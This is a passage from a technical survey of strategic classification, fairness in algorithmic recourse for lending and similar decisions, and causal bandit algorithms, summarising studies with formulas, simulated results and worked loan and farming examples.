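With κ = 2, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. With κ = 6, it falls from 1 to 0.1, rises to 0.92 and eventually alternates between 0.13 and 0.87. A high weight encourages so much gaming that the next model gives the feature almost no weight. Gaming then nearly stops, so the feature becomes informative again and its weight rises.

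Avasarala and colleagues found similar behaviour on partly simulated loan data, where repeated risk minimisation failed to converge at κ = 5, 10 and 15. On credit card data from Taiwan it converged within a few rounds at every value they tried. They proved that convergence is certain if

κ < m / (β·Λ)

where m is the minimum curvature of the loss, β is its smoothness constant, and Λ grows with the strength of the causal effects and falls as actions become more costly. When they estimated these quantities, the condition covered only values of κ up to about 10⁻⁸ on both datasets. The proof relies on a worst-case value of β, so it gives almost no guidance about the values of κ in the experiments.

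A variant that adjusts the weights slightly in each round, instead of refitting them, made steadily smaller changes on both datasets. The resulting models were close to the best that a random search could find. Their advantage over a model that did not account for people's responses grew with κ.

These results are hard to apply to a bank because the model's formula for a* does not include x, so everyone receives the same advice, even people with excellent scores. A regression with a constant term would absorb this uniform shift and keep its weights, but the paper's scoring rule has no constant. The data are also better suited to testing convergence than gaming. In the loan data, the outcome is computed from the loan's size and duration and the person's income and savings, so all four are causes of it. In the Taiwan data, the outcome is a probability that another model predicted from the same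 features.

### Is a person owed acceptance anyway?

König and colleagues argue that a lender who guarantees approval to people who game the classifier has made "a binding commitment to misclassification". One could reply that the lender chose to judge people by their balance, so an applicant who reaches the required balance has done what the lender asked, and that if the balance is a poor guide to repayment, the lender should bear the cost.

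This reply is especially strong for people the classifier has misjudged. Of the vaccinated visitors with symptoms, 35% are free of Covid. A visitor whose symptoms come from hay fever has no Covid to treat, and taking cough drops would correct the hospital's mistake. König and colleagues propose that such people contest the decision using a separate explanation of how the classifier really works. That helps only if somebody at the hospital is willing to review the case.

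Calling a change "gaming" can also prejudge the question. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* acknowledges that the term often reflects a moral judgement, and König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a classifier performs a morally questionable task. They also think that an employer who advised applicants to add contributions on GitHub should honour that advice, even though the applicants remain unqualified.

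As a compromise, König and colleagues suggested in 2021 explaining the whole model to anyone who asks, but guaranteeing acceptance only to people who follow advice that leads to improvement. This seems better than hiding the easy route, which may be unlawful in the EU if the explanation then misrepresents the procedure the lender applied. It still leaves out an applicant who relied on a published rule without asking for advice. There is a good case for a bank honouring the rule, because it wrote the rule and can price the risk, although a borrower who defaults suffers too. The case is much weaker at the hospital, because patients who had no say in the rule would catch the infection.

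People who improve may still be rejected when places are limited. If an employer has ten jobs and a hundred applicants become qualified by earning degrees, the employer will probably raise the threshold, and most of those applicants will not be hired.

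## Is the advice equally costly for people in different groups?

The loan applicant needs a raise of $10,000 to qualify, partly because employers pay members of their ethnic group $5,000 less. The applicant's counterfactual twin, who has a different ethnicity but the same noise terms, earns $5,000 more, saves part of it and has a total of $212,500 under the bank's rule. The bank refuses both of them, so its decision about this applicant is counterfactually fair. But the twin is only $12,500 short of the threshold and could get the loan with a raise of $5,000.

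### Three measures of unequal effort

The simplest measure comes from Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*. They find how far each refused person's features are from the nearest point that the classifier would accept, average these distances within each group, and take the difference. This is the distance gap:

distance gap = |average distance in one group − average distance in the other|

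Gupta and colleagues also showed how to train a classifier that keeps the gap small. They start with a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and add a penalty for the distance gap. Moving the boundary changes who is on the wrong side of it, and therefore whose distances are included in the averages, so they calculate the gap from the previous round's decisions, retrain and repeat.

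They worry that a lender could offer one group only token recourse. It might tell rejected business owners from that group to double their net worth, and those from another to take a cheap course in money management. Some may object that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, but they reply that this assumes the bar was in the right place to begin with.

Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) object in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that distance ignores how one feature affects another. Suppose that members of one group send money to relatives and so save only 10% of any raise, while everyone else saves 30%. Two people, one from each group, both have a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, so they are equally far from the bank's threshold. To reach it, the one who saves 30% needs a raise of $10,000, but the one who saves 10% needs about $16,700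 because less of the raise goes into their balance.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace the distance with the minimum cost of an intervention that would change the decision, according to the causal model. The cost gap is the difference between the groups' average costs. With more than two groups, both the distance-based measure and the cost gap use the largest difference between any two groups.

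Their other measure compares each person with their own counterfactual twin:

individual gap = max |r(v) − r(v_a)|

Here r(v) is the cost of recourse for person v, v_a is the twin whose protected attribute has the value a, and the maximum is over everyone in the data and all values of a. If the bank measures cost by the size of the raise, the loan applicant's cost differs from their twin's by $5,000, so the individual gap is at least that large.

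Both group gaps can be zero while the individual gap is not. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. People in one group have X = U, people in the other have X = 1 − U, and the classifier accepts anyone with X = 1. It refuses half of each group, and every refused person needs the same change, so the group averages match. But each person's twin, who has the same U but belongs to the other group, receives the opposite decision. A refused person may reasonably object that they would have been accepted in the other group, even though the same rule benefits others in their own group.

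### Equal decisions with unequal effort

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that a counterfactually fair classifier can fail all three measures. Their example has a single feature, which could be income relative to the level a lender requires:

X = (2 − A)·U

The protected attribute A is 0 or 1, and U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lender approves anyone with X above zero. Because 2 − A is always positive, X has the same sign as U. Changing A while holding U fixed therefore never changes the decision, so the classifier is counterfactually fair.

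A person with U = −0.5 has an X of −1 if A is 0, so they need to gain 1 unit. If A is 1, their X is −0.5 and they need only half a unit. On average, refused people are also twice as far from the threshold when A is 0 (1.60 units) as when A is 1 (0.80 units). With only one feature there are no side effects, so distance is a reasonable measure of causal cost too.

This lender approves half of each group, and in the example its decisions are always correct, so common statistical tests of fairness would not detect a problem either. But the proof depends on the lender giving only a yes or no. If it gave each applicant a score that rose with X, the twins would receive different scores and the classifier would no longer be counterfactually fair. An auditor who can see the scores is therefore more likely to notice the difference.

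### Restricting what the classifier can use

A lender can remove the individual gap by using only features that the protected attribute does not influence. The classifier then receives the same features for a person and their twin, so the same action works for both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof requires that both can take the same actions at the same cost. That condition fails if, for instance, law or custom keeps one group out of certain jobs.

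A lender can also use inferred noise terms, as it can for counterfactual fairness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared these options on simulated data with three features. The protected attribute affected X1 and X3 but not X2, and X3 also depended on X1 and X2. The table shows the results when all the causal effects were linear. The researchers calculated the gaps from 50 refused people in each group.

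| Classifier | Accuracy | Cost gap | Individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all three features | 89.5% | 0.57 | 2.11 |
| Logistic regression, X2 only | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, X2 and the true noise terms | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, features and protected attribute | 89.5% | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method, same inputs | 66.8% | 0.12 | 0.78 |

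The classifier that used only X2 had no individual gap, but it was wrong about a third of the time. Gupta and colleagues' method lost about as much accuracy and left a substantial individual gap. Adding the noise terms to X2 restored the accuracy without creating an individual gap, but the cost gap was larger than for the classifier that used every feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues take this as evidence that fairness to individuals does not guarantee fairness between groups.

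However, that row is weak evidence because it does not fit the paper's equations, in which the noise terms are independent of the protected attribute. A classifier that used only X2 and the noise terms should therefore have the same average cost for both groups, apart from sampling error, and an accuracy of about 80%. The experiment's inputs probably still contained some information about the protected attribute.

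A group gap can exist without an individual gap when the protected attribute and a feature have a common cause. Suppose that where people's grandparents lived affects both their ethnicity and their inheritance, and that a lender looks only at inherited wealth. Changing a person's ethnicity in the model does not change their inheritance, so there is no individual gap. But refused members of one group may be much poorer than refused members of the other, and so further from the approval threshold.

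The true equations are rarely available outside a simulation, and estimating them can distort the measured cost gap between groups. For one logistic regression on nonlinear causal data, the gap was 0.31 with the true equations, 0.43 with a flexible estimate of them and 0.55 with a linear one. In other cases the estimated gap was too small, which is more worrying because an auditor could then approve an unfair system.

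### A study of census records

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also looked for unequal recourse in Adult, a public dataset of more than 45,000 US census records, often used to predict whether people have a high income. The protected attributes were sex, age (under 38, or 38 and older) and nationality (US or not), which form eight groups. The classifier did not use any of them. The researchers took the causal graph from earlier papers, fitted the equations with neural networks, and searched for the lowest-cost action for each of ten people the classifier had refused in each group, 80 in all.

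The cost gap was largest, at 33.32, between older American women and older women of other nationalities. The distance gap was largest between a different pair, older American men and older non-American women. The average difference between a person and their twins was 24.32, and the largest was 61.53.

The largest difference in cost was for an older non-American woman with a high-school education who worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost way to get a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her twin, an older American man, could get one by going to professional school and working in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5.

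These costs reflect the choice of units more than the effort involved. The woman's cost of 67 is the number of extra hours (92 − 25), and each level of education also counts as about one unit, so going to professional school is rated about as hard as working five or six more hours a week. The more informative result is that changing only a person's sex and nationality in the model led to a different kind of advice. That result still depends on an assumed graph and a small sample, and von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot certify that the actions would work in the real world.

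### Counting the people who need recourse

All three measures leave out how many people in each group need recourse. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and refuses 100 people from the first and 500 from the second, each of whom needs a $10,000 raise to get a loan. The cost gap is zero, but the second group needs five times as much additional income in total.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* by multiplying the average cost among refused people by the share of the group that the classifier refuses. In this example, the result is $1,000 per applicant in one group and $5,000 in the other. When they applied the formula to von Kügelgen and colleagues' linear causal data, Gupta and colleagues' classifier no longer looked fair, because it refused many more people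 from one group, although the average cost among refused people was similar in both.

Barrainkua and colleagues are especially concerned about people who should never have needed recourse. They define a group's social burden as

(average cost for qualified people the classifier refuses) × (share of qualified people it refuses)

A qualified person is someone who would, for example, have repaid the loan. One argument is that, because the ideal burden is zero, a lender should try to reduce the burden on the worst-off group rather than the gap between groups. A lender could close the gap without helping anyone, by making things harder for the better-off group.

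The MISOB training method starts with an ordinary classifier and calculates each qualified person's cost of recourse. It then retrains the classifier with more weight on the people whose costs are highest, and repeats. It does not require data on protected attributes. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and advice from Wachter and colleagues' method, MISOB reduced the worse-off group's burden from 1.29 to 0.79. Accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. The gap in burden between the sexes grew from 0.04 to 0.21, although the burden fell for both. A standard correction that aims for equal acceptance rates among qualified men and women raised the worse-off group's burden to 1.65.

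These experiments measure cost by distance and ignore causal effects. They also require knowing who is qualified. The Adult data records everyone's income, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot directly calculate the burden on people it wrongly refused.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, also found that making predictions fairer does not reliably make recourse fairer. They tested three kinds of classifier on five datasets, four of them about credit, and generated 3,357 counterfactual explanations. Reweighting training examples to balance the groups made predictions fairer in several cases, but raised the average excess distance for disadvantaged groups from 0.0076 to 0.0121. They recommend a different correction, duplicating or removing training examples near the decision boundary. Its main advantage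 was in how far people's new scores exceeded the threshold, but the differences between the corrections on that measure were not statistically significant.

The software that searches for advice had a clearer effect. One program recommended copying the most similar person the classifier had accepted, which significantly increased the extra effort for disadvantaged groups. Another, which could construct new profiles, produced almost no gap in distance. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that the copying method does badly when the data contain few suitable people to copy. A bank may therefore be able to reduce a gap by changing the search software and keeping its classifier, although this study too ignored causal effects.

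### Changing people's circumstances

In the example with X = (2 − A)·U, refused people in one group are twice as far from the threshold because their incomes are more spread out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that only a classifier that approves everyone or no one could make recourse equally costly for both groups.

They suggest a societal intervention instead, meaning a change to the circumstances that produce the data. In their example, the government pays a subsidy s to members of the A = 0 group whose U is below a limit t:

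X = 2U + s if U < t, and X = 2U otherwise

The subsidy s is restricted to at most −2t so that it brings people closer to the threshold but never gets anyone approved by itself. The best limit t is about −0.75, with a subsidy of 1.5. About 45% of refused people in the group receive it, so the average distance for all refused people in the group falls by 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.68, from 1.60 to 0.92. The other group's average is 0.80, so most of the gap disappears.

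A cut-off like this creates its own unfairness. Someone with U = −0.76 moves from −1.52 to −0.02 and is almost certain to qualify soon, while someone with U = −0.74 gets nothing and stays at −1.48. A subsidy that tapered off would avoid this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest using the individual gap to identify the people who would benefit most.

The choice between changing the classifier and changing circumstances partly determines who bears the burden. If the bank changes its classifier, it lends to people it would otherwise have refused, and if they default, the bank and the borrowers share the cost. If a subsidy changes applicants' circumstances, whoever funds it, usually taxpayers, pays. If nothing changes, the burden falls on the applicants, who have to make the effort themselves.

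The most direct remedy for the loan applicant would be for employers to close the $5,000 pay gap, which would put the applicant in the twin's position. This seems the fairest way to divide the costs because the bank did not cause the gap. But the bank can change its classifier this year, while equal pay may take decades, and applicants need loans in the meantime.

### Does robustness imply fairness?

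Another proposal changes only the advice, not the classifier or people's circumstances. Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, start from robust advice and extend the neighbourhood in which it must work to include the applicant's counterfactual twins.

The method changes how the software measures similarity. Continuous features, such as salary, keep an ordinary distance between values, but the distance between any two values of a protected attribute is zero. Mathematicians call this a pseudometric, because a true metric gives zero only when two things are the same. The software combines these distances into an overall distance and considers every change within a radius Δ. It shifts the continuous features, sets the categorical ones directly, and uses the causal model to work out the effects on everything else.

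Changing the applicant's ethnicity uses up none of the permitted distance. The neighbourhood therefore consists of small regions around the applicant and each of their twins:

B(v) = the union of B_a(v_a) over all values a of the protected attribute

The twins all have the same neighbourhood, so advice that works throughout it is the same for each of them and has the same cost. In this sense, robustness implies fairness. The radius must be small enough to exclude people who differ in other categorical features, such as occupation, from the neighbourhood. The twins must also have the same feasible actions at the same cost.

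Ehyaei and colleagues derive an exact formula for a linear causal model and a linear classifier. The protected attribute has no causes in the model, all the other features are continuous and changeable, and effort is the overall change in a person's features, including knock-on changes. As the radius shrinks to zero, the cost of fair advice approaches

max r(v_a) over all values a

which is the cost for whichever twin has the hardest task. In the bank example, the applicant needs a $10,000 raise and the twin needs $5,000, so fair advice tells both of them to get $10,000. The next table adds the margin that protects against a $1,000 shortfall in savings.

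| Advice | Raise for the applicant | Raise for the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Robust to a $1,000 shortfall | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Fair | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fair and robust to a $1,000 shortfall | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Ordinary robust advice leaves the $5,000 difference in place. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, ordinary recourse is individually fair only if the protected attribute has no total effect on the score. Here the total effect is $12,500, with $5,000 coming through the salary and $7,500 through savings.

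Ehyaei and colleagues simulated 10,000 people at a time with linear and nonlinear causal models and trained several kinds of classifier. They divided the largest difference in recourse cost between twins by the average recourse cost. This ratio ranged from 0.36 to 2.25 for ordinary robust advice and was always zero for fair robust advice. The definition of fair robust advice guarantees a ratio of zero, so the zeros show that the software solved the problem correctly. They also examined more than 195,000 census records from California, where women tended to face a harder path to a high income than their male twins.

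This kind of fairness only gives the twin harder advice. It doesn't help the loan applicant, who still needs $10,000. The bank will still approve the twin after a $5,000 raise, so the twin will waste effort unless they discover this and ignore the advice. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies lenders who deliberately withhold some of the available recourse. It defines the resulting social cost as the extra effort people have to make, which often differed between groups in its experiments.

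The guarantee also excludes people whose twins receive a different decision. If an applicant's total is $215,000, their twin's would be $227,500, so the bank would refuse the applicant but approve the twin. These applicants have the strongest complaint about discrimination, and equalising the advice cannot address it.

Later research applied the same idea to classifiers. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) introduces CAPI fairness, which combines individual fairness, robustness and causal structure. This seems a better use of the method, since a classifier that treats twins alike changes what people have to do to get a loan. *Causal Fair Metric* (Ehyaei, 2023) proposes learning the similarity measure from data when no structural causal model is available. A learned measure still needs outside information or assumptions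 about which people are comparable, because data alone cannot reveal individual counterfactuals.

### Different starting points and repeated attempts

Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, argue that effort should count in an applicant's favour. They imagine two pupils, Anne and Dawn, who apply for a gifted programme. Anne scores just below the cut-off and Dawn scores much lower, a gap probably due to their families' circumstances. Both improve a great deal. Anne gets in at her next attempt, but Dawn still has not got in after reapplying three times.

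According to substantive equality of opportunity, people's prospects should not depend on circumstances outside their control. Bell and colleagues use the economist John Roemer's version, which compares people only with others in the same circumstances. Under this version, Dawn's achievement should be measured against that of pupils who started where she did.

They propose two measures that cover repeated attempts. Effort-to-recourse is the total effort that successful applicants made after their first refusal, and time-to-recourse is how long they took. In their simulations, 1,000 people competed for 100 places in each of 20 rounds, and 100 new people joined each round. The lower-scoring members of the disadvantaged group started up to three standard deviations behind those of the advantaged group. The table shows results for the largest gap. The effort ratio is the disadvantaged group's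 effort per success divided by the advantaged group's, and the delay is how many more rounds the disadvantaged group took.

| Who tries harder | Selection | Effort ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Highest scores overall | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Neither | Highest scores in each group | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| Advantaged group, twice as hard | Highest scores overall | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Advantaged group, twice as hard | Highest scores in each group | 0.98 | −0.03 |
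| Disadvantaged group, twice as hard | Highest scores overall | 1.61 | −0.17 |
| Disadvantaged group, twice as hard | Highest scores in each group | 1.67 | −0.05 |

When everyone competed together, the disadvantaged group had to try twice as hard to succeed about as quickly as the other group. Choosing the highest scorers from each group separately, in proportion to the group's size, almost eliminated the delay between groups in every case. This method did not reduce the effort ratio when the disadvantaged group was already trying harder, probably because its members had to outdo equally hard-working people from their own group.

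Bell and colleagues also tried Gupta and colleagues' method. In one experiment, repeated retraining gradually reversed the decision boundary until the advice encouraged people to make their scores worse, which shows that constraining distance alone does not prevent a classifier from favoring worse scores.

Selecting people within groups requires the decision-maker to use the protected attribute, which US law generally forbids in lending. The decision-maker also has to accept some people with lower scores than others it refuses, and Bell and colleagues did not measure the resulting loss. The case for rewarding effort seems stronger for a school, which can teach the pupils it admits, than for a bank, whose borrowers must repay regardless of where they started. All these results come from simulations. Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset of real recourse, and write that even the standard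 bank-loan example "does not seem to exist outside of literature".

### Is it meaningful to intervene on race or sex?

The individual gap and the counterfactual twin both assume that the question "What if this person had a different ethnicity?" has a definite answer. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, doubt that it always does. Causal models require variables to be modular, so that an outside action can change one variable's equation without changing the others. Census categories such as race, ethnicity, birthplace and socioeconomic status are partly defined in terms of each other, so it may be impossible to change one without the others. Bynum and colleagues add that it can be unclear what such an intervention would refer to.

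The loan applicant's twin depends on what it means to change the applicant's ethnicity. If the intervention changes only what employers believe about it, the result is reasonably clear. Employers pay $5,000 more, and the rest of the applicant's history stays the same. If the intervention means being born into another ethnic group, the applicant might have had different parents, schools and neighbours. Suppose they would also have inherited $1,000 more. The twin's total is then $217,500 and the raise they need is $3,000, which is $7,000 less than the applicant needs instead of $5,000 less. If enough of the history changes, it is no longer obvious that the twin is the same person.

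Sex may be easier to handle because chance largely determines it at conception, independently of the parents' wealth or address. But a researcher still has to decide whether the counterfactual changes a woman's sex from birth, along with her education and choice of career, or only how an employer sees her now.

The cost gap avoids this objection because it doesn't require imagining a change to anyone's ethnicity. It uses a causal model to predict what happens when people get a raise or save more, and then compares real members of each group. However, it cannot detect unfairness that averages out within a group.

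Bynum and colleagues propose backtracking counterfactuals as an alternative that still applies to individuals. An ordinary counterfactual replaces one of the model's equations, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps them all and changes the starting conditions, meaning the values of the noise terms, to ones that would have led to another outcome. For the loan applicant, the question becomes what salary and savings would have got them the loan, given their actual ethnicity.

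To answer it, an analyst specifies which noise terms a person could have changed, holds the others fixed, and finds the distribution of the changeable features among the possibilities that end in approval:

P(S* | Ŷ* = approved, Ŷ = refused, X = x, A = a)

S contains the features that represent opportunity, and the asterisks mark the alternative situation. The analyst can compare this distribution with the one for everybody, or for everyone the bank refused. The analyst separately calculates the effort needed to get from the actual features to the alternative ones.

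Bynum and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires anyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. A majority applicant can get the job with either a qualified or an unqualified profile, while a minority applicant needs a qualified one. Comparing the profiles that lead to a job in each group reveals the discrimination without hypothetically changing anyone's group.

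The method avoids one difficult judgement, but the analyst still has to decide what the applicant could have changed, and whether a feature such as savings reflects merit or access to money. If the analyst treats low pay as something the applicant could have changed, employers' discrimination appears as part of the effort required. If the analyst treats low pay as fixed, the applicant appears to have fewer opportunities.

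## How does a causal graph help a bandit algorithm choose what to try?

The loan applicant may get only one or two more attempts, so they need to know in advance what an action will do. A bank with thousands of borrowers can instead test an action on some of them. But testing many actions separately takes a long time and exposes many borrowers to bad options. A causal graph lets the bank use one trial as evidence about several actions and rule out some actions without trying them.

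### Learning about several arms from one trial

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) introduced the causal bandit problem with the example of a farmer who wants a good harvest. Temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture affect her crop. Each season she can control at most one of them, for instance by using shades or heat lamps to make the temperature low or high. Her seven arms are the two settings of each factor and the option of leaving everything alone, written do(). At the end of the season she sees the values of all three factors and whether the crop succeeded.

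In general, the learner knows the causal graph and the permitted interventions, but not how likely each intervention is to succeed. One variable in the graph, Y, is the reward. In each round, the learner picks an intervention and then observes the other variables. Lattimore and colleagues measure simple regret, which suits a farmer who experiments for a fixed number of seasons and then sticks to one method.

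Suppose the farmer leaves everything alone, and the season turns out hot, dry and rich in the nutrient. An ordinary bandit algorithm would record one result for do(). But in her graph the three factors vary independently and each affects the crop directly, with no confounders. A naturally hot season therefore has the same chance of success as one she heated with lamps:

P(Y = 1 | do(Xi = j)) = P(Y = 1 | Xi = j)

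So the same season also gives her evidence about heating the field, drying it and adding the nutrient.

### Dividing the rounds between observing and intervening

A problem of this shape is called a parallel bandit. It has N independent causes, each equal to 0 or 1, and 2N + 1 arms. Lattimore and colleagues proposed the following algorithm for a budget of T rounds:

1. Leave everything alone for the first T/2 rounds. Estimate the reward of each arm do(Xi = j) from the rounds in which Xi happened to equal j.
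2. Find the values that rarely occurred.
3. Divide the other T/2 rounds equally among the arms that set those rare values, and estimate their rewards again.
4. Choose the arm with the highest estimated reward.

The cut-off for "rare" comes from a quantity called m(q), where q lists the probability that each cause equals 1 when left alone. For a whole number τ from 2 to N, let I_τ be the set of causes that have a value with a probability below 1/τ. Then

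m(q) = the smallest τ for which I_τ contains at most τ causes

The algorithm estimates m(q) from the first half of the rounds and treats a value as rare if it occurred in at most 1/m of them. More common values occur at least about T/(2m) times in the first half. At most m values are rare, so each of them gets at least T/(2m) rounds in the second half. Every arm therefore gets at least about T/(2m) observations.

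With 50 causes and 1,000 rounds, an algorithm that ignored the graph and divided its rounds equally among all 101 arms would try each about 10 times. If every cause is 0 or 1 with equal probability, no value has a probability below 1/2, so I_2 is empty and m(q) = 2. The 500 rounds of observation then provide about 250 results for each value of each cause.

Now suppose that 10 of the causes equal 1 in only 1% of rounds. They belong to I_τ for every τ up to 50, so the smallest τ that is at least the size of I_τ is 10, and m(q) = 10. Each rare value appears only about five times in the first half, but the second half provides 50 trials of each. If those 10 causes equalled 1 in 20% of rounds, they would drop out of I_τ at τ = 5, so m(q) would be 5.

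Lattimore and colleagues proved that the algorithm's simple regret is at most of the order of

√((m/T) · log(NT/m))

and that no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of √(m/T). An algorithm that ignores the graph cannot guarantee better than the order of √(N/T). The last column of the table compares √(m/T) with √(N/T), leaving out constants and logarithms.

| The 50 causes when left alone | m(q) | Observations of the least-tested setting | Regret bound with the graph |
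|---|---|---|---|
| All balanced | 2 | about 250 | 5 times smaller |
| 40 balanced, 10 equal to 1 in 1% of rounds | 10 | about 50 | 2.2 times smaller |
| All always equal to 0 | 50 | 10 | The same |

The regret bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so a bound five times smaller lets the learner reach the same guarantee in about 1/25 as many rounds. The guarantee is loose, however. With the constants in the proof, it only ensures a simple regret below about 0.28 after 10,000 rounds with 50 balanced causes.

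In a simulation with 50 causes and m = 2, the best arm succeeded 80% of the time and the others 50%. Averaged over 10,000 runs, regret fell faster for the causal algorithm than for Successive Rejects, a standard method that eliminates the worst-looking arms in stages. When Lattimore and colleagues raised m towards N, the causal algorithm did worse than Successive Rejects. It does not use the rewards to choose which arms to test, so it keeps testing arms that are clearly bad.

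### When causes affect each other

In most graphs, observing a value is different from setting it, and an intervention can reveal more than observation. For example, in a chain where each variable copies the one before it and the first is naturally 0, observation never shows what happens when any of them is 1. Setting the first variable to 1 makes all the others 1, so it reveals the reward of every arm do(Xi = 1) at once.

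Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm for general graphs therefore draws arms at random from a fixed mix and uses each result to update the estimate for every arm. For arm a, it multiplies the reward by the weight

P(observed values of Y's direct causes | a) / Q(the same values)

where Q is the probability of those values under the whole mix of arms. If they are twice as likely under arm a as under the mix, the result counts double for a. The algorithm ignores results with very large weights, since a few of them could dominate the estimate. Its regret bound has the same form as before, with m replaced by the largest average weight of any arm, which a good mix keeps as small as possible. However, the learner has to know in advance how every intervention affects the direct causes of the reward.

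*Causal Bandits with Propagating Inference* (Yabe, Hatano and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement. Its algorithm estimates how each variable responds to its direct causes, then combines these estimates to calculate the reward of any arm, including arms it has never tried. It uses the first third of the rounds to find out which interventions best produce each combination of causes, and the rest to refine its estimates.

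One of their tests, on a tree of 31 variables, shows why this saves so many trials. Sixteen starting variables affected the reward through a series of others. Each arm set eight of the 16 to 1 and the other eight to 0, so there were 12,870 arms. But the other 15 variables each had only two direct causes, with four possible combinations of values, so the learner had to estimate just 60 probabilities.

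The simple regret is at most of the order of

√(max(γ*, N) · log(|A|·T) / T)

where |A| is the number of arms, and γ* is at most N times the number of unknown probabilities. The number of arms matters only through its logarithm.

Yabe and colleagues also used the structures of two published networks, Alarm with 37 variables and Water with 32, and filled in the probabilities at random. Their algorithm had lower average regret than a standard one in every test. On Alarm, with 793 or 3,796 arms and at most 464 rounds, the difference was more than 0.2, partly because the standard algorithm did not have enough rounds to try each arm once. These results are averages of only 10 runs, and they used a faster version of the algorithm that their proof may not cover.

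With few arms, the gain can be much smaller. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) works through an example graph with three variables and three arms. Accounting for which arms are likely to be best under the causal model lowers the bound on cumulative regret by 9%, from about 1.28√T to 1.17√T. The calculation leaves out what can be learned about one arm by trying another, so the real benefit may be larger.

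### Why setting every variable can be a mistake

Lee and Bareinboim (2018) showed in *Structural Causal Bandits* that when there are hidden confounders, controlling more variables does not always give a learner a better result.

Suppose a bank wants borrowers to pay on time. Half of them get their wages at the start of the month and half in the middle, and they pay on time only if the due date matches their payday. The bank does not know their paydays. Borrowers request a due date (Z), and the request determines the actual due date (X), which affects whether they pay on time (Y). The graph is Z → X → Y, with payday (U) as a hidden confounder of Z and Y.

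If the bank does nothing, borrowers request the date that suits them and everyone pays on time. If the bank sets one due date for everybody, half of them miss it. This is the same model as a numerical example by Lee and Bareinboim, in which U is the result of a fair coin toss and

Z = 1 − U, X = Z, and Y = 1 if X differs from U

Setting no variables gives a reward of 1 every time, while setting X gives that reward only half the time. An algorithm that sets both Z and X in every round therefore never finds the best arm.

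In another version, Z is a payroll setting that schedules the payment either on payday or two weeks later. The due date now depends on both the setting and the payday, so U confounds X and Y. Without intervention, half of the borrowers choose each setting.

| What the bank sets | On-time payment if borrowers request a date | On-time payment with the payroll setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 50% |
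| Z only, at its best value | 50% | 100% |
| X only, at its best value | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

The bank should choose the payroll setting (Z) and leave the due date (X) alone. If it also fixes the due date, it removes the link between due date and payday that made the payroll setting work.

### Finding the variables worth setting

A bank that knew only the graph could not tell which row of the table was best, but it could shorten the list of rows to try. Once the bank sets the due date, X, also setting Z changes nothing, because Z affects payment only through X. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set if it contains no such redundant variables. Both versions of the example have three minimal intervention sets: no variables, Z alone and X alone.

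A possibly optimal minimal intervention set is one that is strictly the best choice in at least one model with the given graph. When borrowers request a date, setting Z alone cannot beat setting X alone, because any value of Z leads to some mix of due dates, and a mix cannot do better on average than the best date in it. The bank therefore only has to compare doing nothing with setting X.

Lee and Bareinboim find these sets from the graph as follows, ignoring variables that have no influence on the reward:

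1. Start a group that contains only the reward.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden confounder with a member of the group, and every variable that a member affects. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. The direct causes of the group that lie outside it form a possibly optimal set.
4. Choose some variables, delete all the arrows into them as an intervention would, and repeat the procedure to look for other sets.

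When borrowers request a date, the group starts with payment. Payday links payment to the request, and the request affects the due date, so the group grows to include all three. Nothing outside the group affects them, so doing nothing is possibly optimal. If the arrow into the due date is deleted, the group contains only payment, and the due date is its direct cause, so setting the due date (X) is the other option. With the payroll setting, the group contains only payment and the due date, and its outside cause is Z.

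Lee and Bareinboim proved that this procedure finds every possibly optimal set and no others. If no hidden confounder links the reward to the variables that influence it, the only such set is the set of all the reward's direct causes. They also gave a faster version that skips most combinations. In a graph with six variables, it examined four altered graphs instead of 32.

They tested the idea in three simulations, each repeated 300 times, by giving standard bandit algorithms different lists of arms. The table shows the average cumulative regret, with the number of arms in brackets.

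| Simulation | Rounds | Possibly optimal sets | Minimal sets | Every combination | All variables at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounders | 1,000 | 3 (4) | 48 (49) | 72 (81) | 12 (16) |
| Same graph as the payroll example | 1,000 | 16 (4) | 21 (5) | 43 (9) | 272 (4) |
| Six variables, two hidden confounders | 10,000 | 91 (16) | 472 (75) | 1,469 (243) | 2,785 (32) |

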